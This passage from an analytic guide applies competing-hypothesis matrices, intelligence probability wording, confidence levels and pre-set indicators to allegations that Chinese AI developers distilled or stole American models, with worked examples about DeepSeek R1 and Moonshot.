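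Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, propose to automate the whole matrix. Their system asks a model which signs would distinguish the hypotheses, how strongly each sign appears in each news article, and how far each sign supports each hypothesis. It then calculates:

score of a hypothesis = sum over all articles and signs of (diagnosticity of the sign × strength of the sign in the article × support for the hypothesis)

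The diagnosticity is the variance of a sign's support across the hypotheses, so a sign that supports all of them equally has zero diagnosticity. This improves on ordinary analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) by using supporting evidence and automatically removing useless evidence. But the formula omits base rates. It also adds up articles, so ten newspapers repeating one accusation would count roughly ten times. The draft has no full results yet. It cites Dhami and colleagues as showing that ACH reduces bias when people apply it rigorously, but their study found mixed evidence on bias and no gain in accuracy.

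### How far the results apply to theft cases

A theft case is much harder than the tribe problem because nobody tells the analyst how common each clue is, the hypotheses overlap, and somebody may have planted the evidence. The researchers argue that a technique that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. That's reasonable but not certain, because one purpose of a matrix is to help people keep track of more evidence than they can remember, and twelve clues hardly require that. ACH seemed to help beginners in the MITRE experiment, which had 60 pieces of conflicting evidence.

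The underlying mistakes probably carry over. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter reporting a meta-analysis, found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or the order of the evidence affects intelligence work differently from other kinds of judgment. Forgetting base rates, counting a report twice and giving probabilities that add up to 150% are errors of logic in any subject. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The 35% improvement comes from one problem with one set of right answers, and from analysts whose probabilities added up to far more than 100%. An analyst whose probabilities already add up to 100% would gain nothing from that correction.

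None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check, role-play or the allied-country test, so the case for them rests on argument and on past failures they might have prevented.

### Changes the results support

The clearest improvement is to put the base rates in the first row of the matrix before anyone enters evidence. This takes almost no effort and corrects the omission that most harmed judgments in the tribe problem.

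The next is to multiply probabilities, as in the R1 example, instead of adding up minuses. Eight of the analysts who worked without ACH used probabilities but added them up, which can give the wrong answer. If one hypothesis makes two pieces of evidence 80% and 5% likely, and another makes both 40% likely, adding favours the first by 85 to 80, while multiplying correctly favours the second by 16% to 4%. Analysts can learn this sort of reasoning fairly quickly. Karvetski and Mandel describe a test by Mandel in which only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable. After brief training with diagrams that count cases, much like counting flagged models out of 1,000, 83% did.

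An analyst should group reports that share a source before rating them, since pointing out the overlap afterwards may not help. To avoid the unpacking effect, she can estimate the probability of theft as a whole, then divide it between theft of weights and theft of methods. If she estimates those two first, she should check whether she believes their sum.

It may also help to put the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual ACH layout. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people who saw this layout were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw the usual one. Reading along a row lets them consider one hypothesis at a time. Nobody seems to have repeated this result, and few of the participants were anything like intelligence analysts, but swapping the rows and columns takes no extra work.

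Finally, if the case is important enough, two or three analysts should each fill in a matrix without seeing the others' figures, compare their results, and then average their probabilities. If one gives theft 5% and another 40%, the average of 22.5% is probably safer than either estimate, but the analysts will learn more by finding out which row of the matrix they disagree about.

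## Writing the judgment and checking someone else's

A minister who reads an assessment of a rival's AI will probably remember only one or two sentences. If those sentences are vague, she may think the analyst meant a 90% chance when he meant 58%, and nobody will be able to tell later whether he was right.

American intelligence agencies share a standard for writing such sentences, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI has since amended the directive and approved it again in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards* page.

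### The scale of probability words

An analyst who puts a probability into words has to use one of the two sets of terms in this table. The last column shows where the R1 example's results fall.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability | R1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Theft (1%) |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Knowledge carried by people (10%) |
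| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Distillation (31%) |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Own work (58%) |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | |

Readers without the table in front of them supply their own numbers for the words. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 members of the public, mostly Australians, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. Some participants saw only the words, some could open the table through a link or a pop-up, and some saw the official range in brackets after the word.

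The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this measure was too harsh. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. They recalculated the results without this penalty:

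| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, recalculated | Best estimate in the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up with the range | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Putting the official range in brackets next to the word clearly works best. Fewer than half of the people who had a link or a pop-up used it, and those who did still had an overlap of only 44% and 49% on the original measure. But even with brackets, 18% of best estimates fell outside the official range. Ministers may do better than the public, though Wintle and colleagues cite a study of Canadian analysts whose understanding of the terms didn't match the official scales either.

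On average, participants took "likely" to mean 73% and "unlikely" to mean 29%. A reader told only that R1 was "likely" DeepSeek's own work and "unlikely" to depend on distillation would therefore infer a 44-point gap, when the real gap is 27 points.

Wording can also influence decisions directly. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", though other people gave both phrases the same probability. Using numbers avoids most of this effect. Analysts sometimes object that a number looks like a measurement. Members of a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection in 2004, when the unit began putting figures such as "1/10" beside its words for probability, but they got used to the practice.

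### How likely, and how confident

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good a basis the analyst has for that estimate. She can be very confident in a 50% estimate, as with a coin she has tossed a thousand times, or have little confidence in it because she knows almost nothing about the subject.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers may interpret the combination differently. One reader might take "we have high confidence that DeepSeek likely distilled" to mean a 65% chance and another a 95% chance. Duke (2023) likewise warns in *Probability and confidence* that decision-makers may misunderstand how confidence and likelihood relate.

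"Low confidence" is vague. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three things it can describe: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information might change the estimate. In the R1 example, the main sources on both sides had a stake in the answer. Reasonable changes to the assumptions put the probability that R1 was DeepSeek's own work anywhere from 31% to 70%, and one release of company logs could nearly double the probability of distillation. The same changes never raised the probability of theft above 6%, so an analyst can have more confidence in the theft estimate.

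The reason for low confidence is more useful than the label. A minister who learns that logs might settle the question next month can postpone her decision, but she gains nothing by waiting if the evidence will never improve.

### A sample assessment

Here is how an analyst might report the R1 example. The matrix in that example covered only what R1 depended on, so the figures for collecting answers (85%) and training on them (50%) are new. Like the other figures, they are illustrative.

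> R1's reasoning ability in January 2025 was likely (about 60%) DeepSeek's own work. DeepSeek very likely (85%) collected American models' answers in bulk before then, and there is a roughly even chance (50%) that it trained R1 on them. It is unlikely (30%) that R1 would have fallen well short without those answers. There is almost no chance (1%) that R1 depended on stolen weights or unpublished methods. We have low confidence in ranking own work above distillation, because the ranking depends on our starting odds. It also assumes that a distiller would probably not publish a method others could replicate. If that assumption is wrong, the two explanations are about equally likely. Company logs showing bulk requests for worked solutions in autumn 2024 would raise the probability of distillation to nearly 60%.

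The analyst has rounded her figures because they rest partly on guesses. A longer version would add the 10% for knowledge carried by people. The probabilities that DeepSeek collected, used and needed the answers fall from 85% to 50% to 30%, as they must, because each claim can be true only if the one before it is. She doesn't say how many months distillation saved, because she has no defensible estimate of how long DeepSeek would have taken without it.

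A poor version might read:

> We assess with high confidence that DeepSeek likely stole American AI technology to build R1. OpenAI, Microsoft and the White House have all pointed to evidence of this. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's best model within months and at a tiny fraction of the cost, which no Chinese company could have done alone. The theft may have saved DeepSeek years.

Besides mixing confidence with likelihood, the writer never says what DeepSeek allegedly stole. "American AI technology" could mean weights, a chatbot's answers or a published paper, so hardly any finding could contradict the claim. The three accusers probably relied on the same logs. They do have real evidence. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. But the writer uses this evidence of collection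 to support a claim about what DeepSeek needed.

The writer also presents an assumption about Chinese companies as a fact. "May have saved it years" will never turn out to be wrong, because "may" covers everything from 1% to 99%. The writer doesn't mention any other explanation or any evidence that would change the conclusion.

### Choosing indicators in advance

ODNI also expects analysts to identify indicators that would change their judgments. An indicator works best with a date and a threshold, because otherwise people tend to decide afterwards that it confirmed what they already thought. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios argued in his April 2026 memo that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting distillation. This prediction is reasonable, but it has no date or threshold, so nobody can say when it has failed.

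An analyst could make her judgment testable. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind the best American models and loses access to them on 1 January 2027. She decides beforehand to measure the gap again on 1 October, on the same index, and to count seven months or more as a slowdown. A gap of seven months would mean the developer had made only six months' worth of American progress in nine months. She would learn little by checking much earlier, because the developer could still be releasing models trained on answers it had already collected.

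She also writes down how likely each result is under each hypothesis. These figures, and those for two other indicators, are invented:

| Indicator | Check on | Threshold | If the developer depends on distillation | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap behind the best American models | 1 October 2027 | Seven months or more | 60% | 20% |
| Outsiders repeat its published method without American models' answers | 31 December 2027 | At least 90% of its score | 20% | 50% |
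| It opens dated training records to an outside examiner | 1 July 2027 | Examiner confirms the set is complete | 10% | 25% |

If she starts with a 30% probability that the developer depends on distillation, a slowdown would raise it to 56%, and no slowdown would lower it to 18%. Her figures imply a 32% chance of a slowdown (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2). Others can score this forecast in October, even if nobody finds out what the developer did. One forecast proves little, but over many forecasts, events she rates at about 30% should happen about 30% of the time.

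It is hard to tell whether the developer has lost access, since it can switch to another model. The September advisory describes MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The analyst therefore also needs a threshold for what counts as lost access, such as a 90% fall in the traffic that each major American company detects from the developer. If the traffic doesn't fall that far, she should record that the test never took place, and not count continued progress as evidence of independence. She should also watch a Chinese developer that has similar chips and distils little. If both developers slow down, a shortage of chips is the more likely cause.

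### Deciding when to act

The threshold for acting given earlier, F ÷ (F + M), is the probability at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected harm. If p is the probability that a suspicion is right, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm of acting wrongly, and doing nothing has an expected harm of p × M, where M is the harm of wrongly ignoring the suspicion. The threshold therefore depends only on how harmful each mistake would be.

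In the sample assessment, different actions also depend on different judgments. An American company deciding whether to close suspicious accounts needs to know only whether DeepSeek is collecting its answers. If leaving a distiller's account open does twice as much harm as closing an honest customer's, the threshold is 33%, and the 85% probability that DeepSeek is collecting answers is well above it. Sanctions intended to slow DeepSeek down make sense only if it needs those answers. If wrongly imposing sanctions would do as much harm as wrongly withholding them, the threshold is 50%, and the 30% probability that DeepSeek needs the answers is too low. A government that wants sanctions as a punishment could reasonably rely on the 85% instead, but it should say that punishment is the aim.

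None of these consequences should affect the probability, because they differ from reader to reader. If the analyst reported 55% instead of 30% because she feared the government would miss a real case, she would also mislead a company that was using the same report to decide whether to buy DeepSeek's services. When somebody later scored her forecasts, her mistakes about the evidence would be mixed up with her views on policy.

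The same temptation exists in any debate about whether to act. Before the American raid on Abbottabad in 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living there (Friedman and Zeckhauser, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, 2014). An adviser who lowered his estimate because he thought the raid was too dangerous would have counted the danger twice, once in the probability and again in his advice.

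### Questions for judging an assessment

A reader can put these questions to an accusation by a government or a company, or to a denial by the accused:

1. What exactly does the author think the rival took? "Technology" and "capabilities" are too vague to check.
2. Does the author judge separately whether the rival took something, used it and needed it? In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation made development "significantly shorter", but the summary doesn't say by how much.
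3. Does every main judgment have a probability? In the advisory's summary, "likely" applies only to the Chinese government's awareness, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as an inference without direct evidence. The larger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development, has no probability.
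4. Which other explanations did the author consider, and how likely were they to begin with?
5. Would the evidence be much less likely if the conclusion were false? Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, point out that weekly usage of Chinese models had exceeded that of American ones for 19 weeks running. People use good, cheap models however the developers made them. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some experts highlighted K3's technical innovations, but a developer can innovate and distil at the same time.
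6. How many of the sources are independent? OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported. The agencies had named Moonshot three weeks earlier, and if they relied on OpenAI's logs, the second accusation adds little.
7. What does the author stand to gain? OpenAI competes with Moonshot, China's commerce ministry is defending Chinese companies, and SecureWorld sees the advisory as part of a wider White House policy push. None of this makes their claims false, but it's a reason to rely more on details that an opponent could disprove.
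8. Which assumption would change the conclusion if it were wrong, and would the author assume the same about a French company?
9. Do the dates and figures fit the public record? Some of those in the September advisory don't.
10. What finding, by what date, would change the author's mind? If the author can't name one, nobody will be able to check the judgment later.
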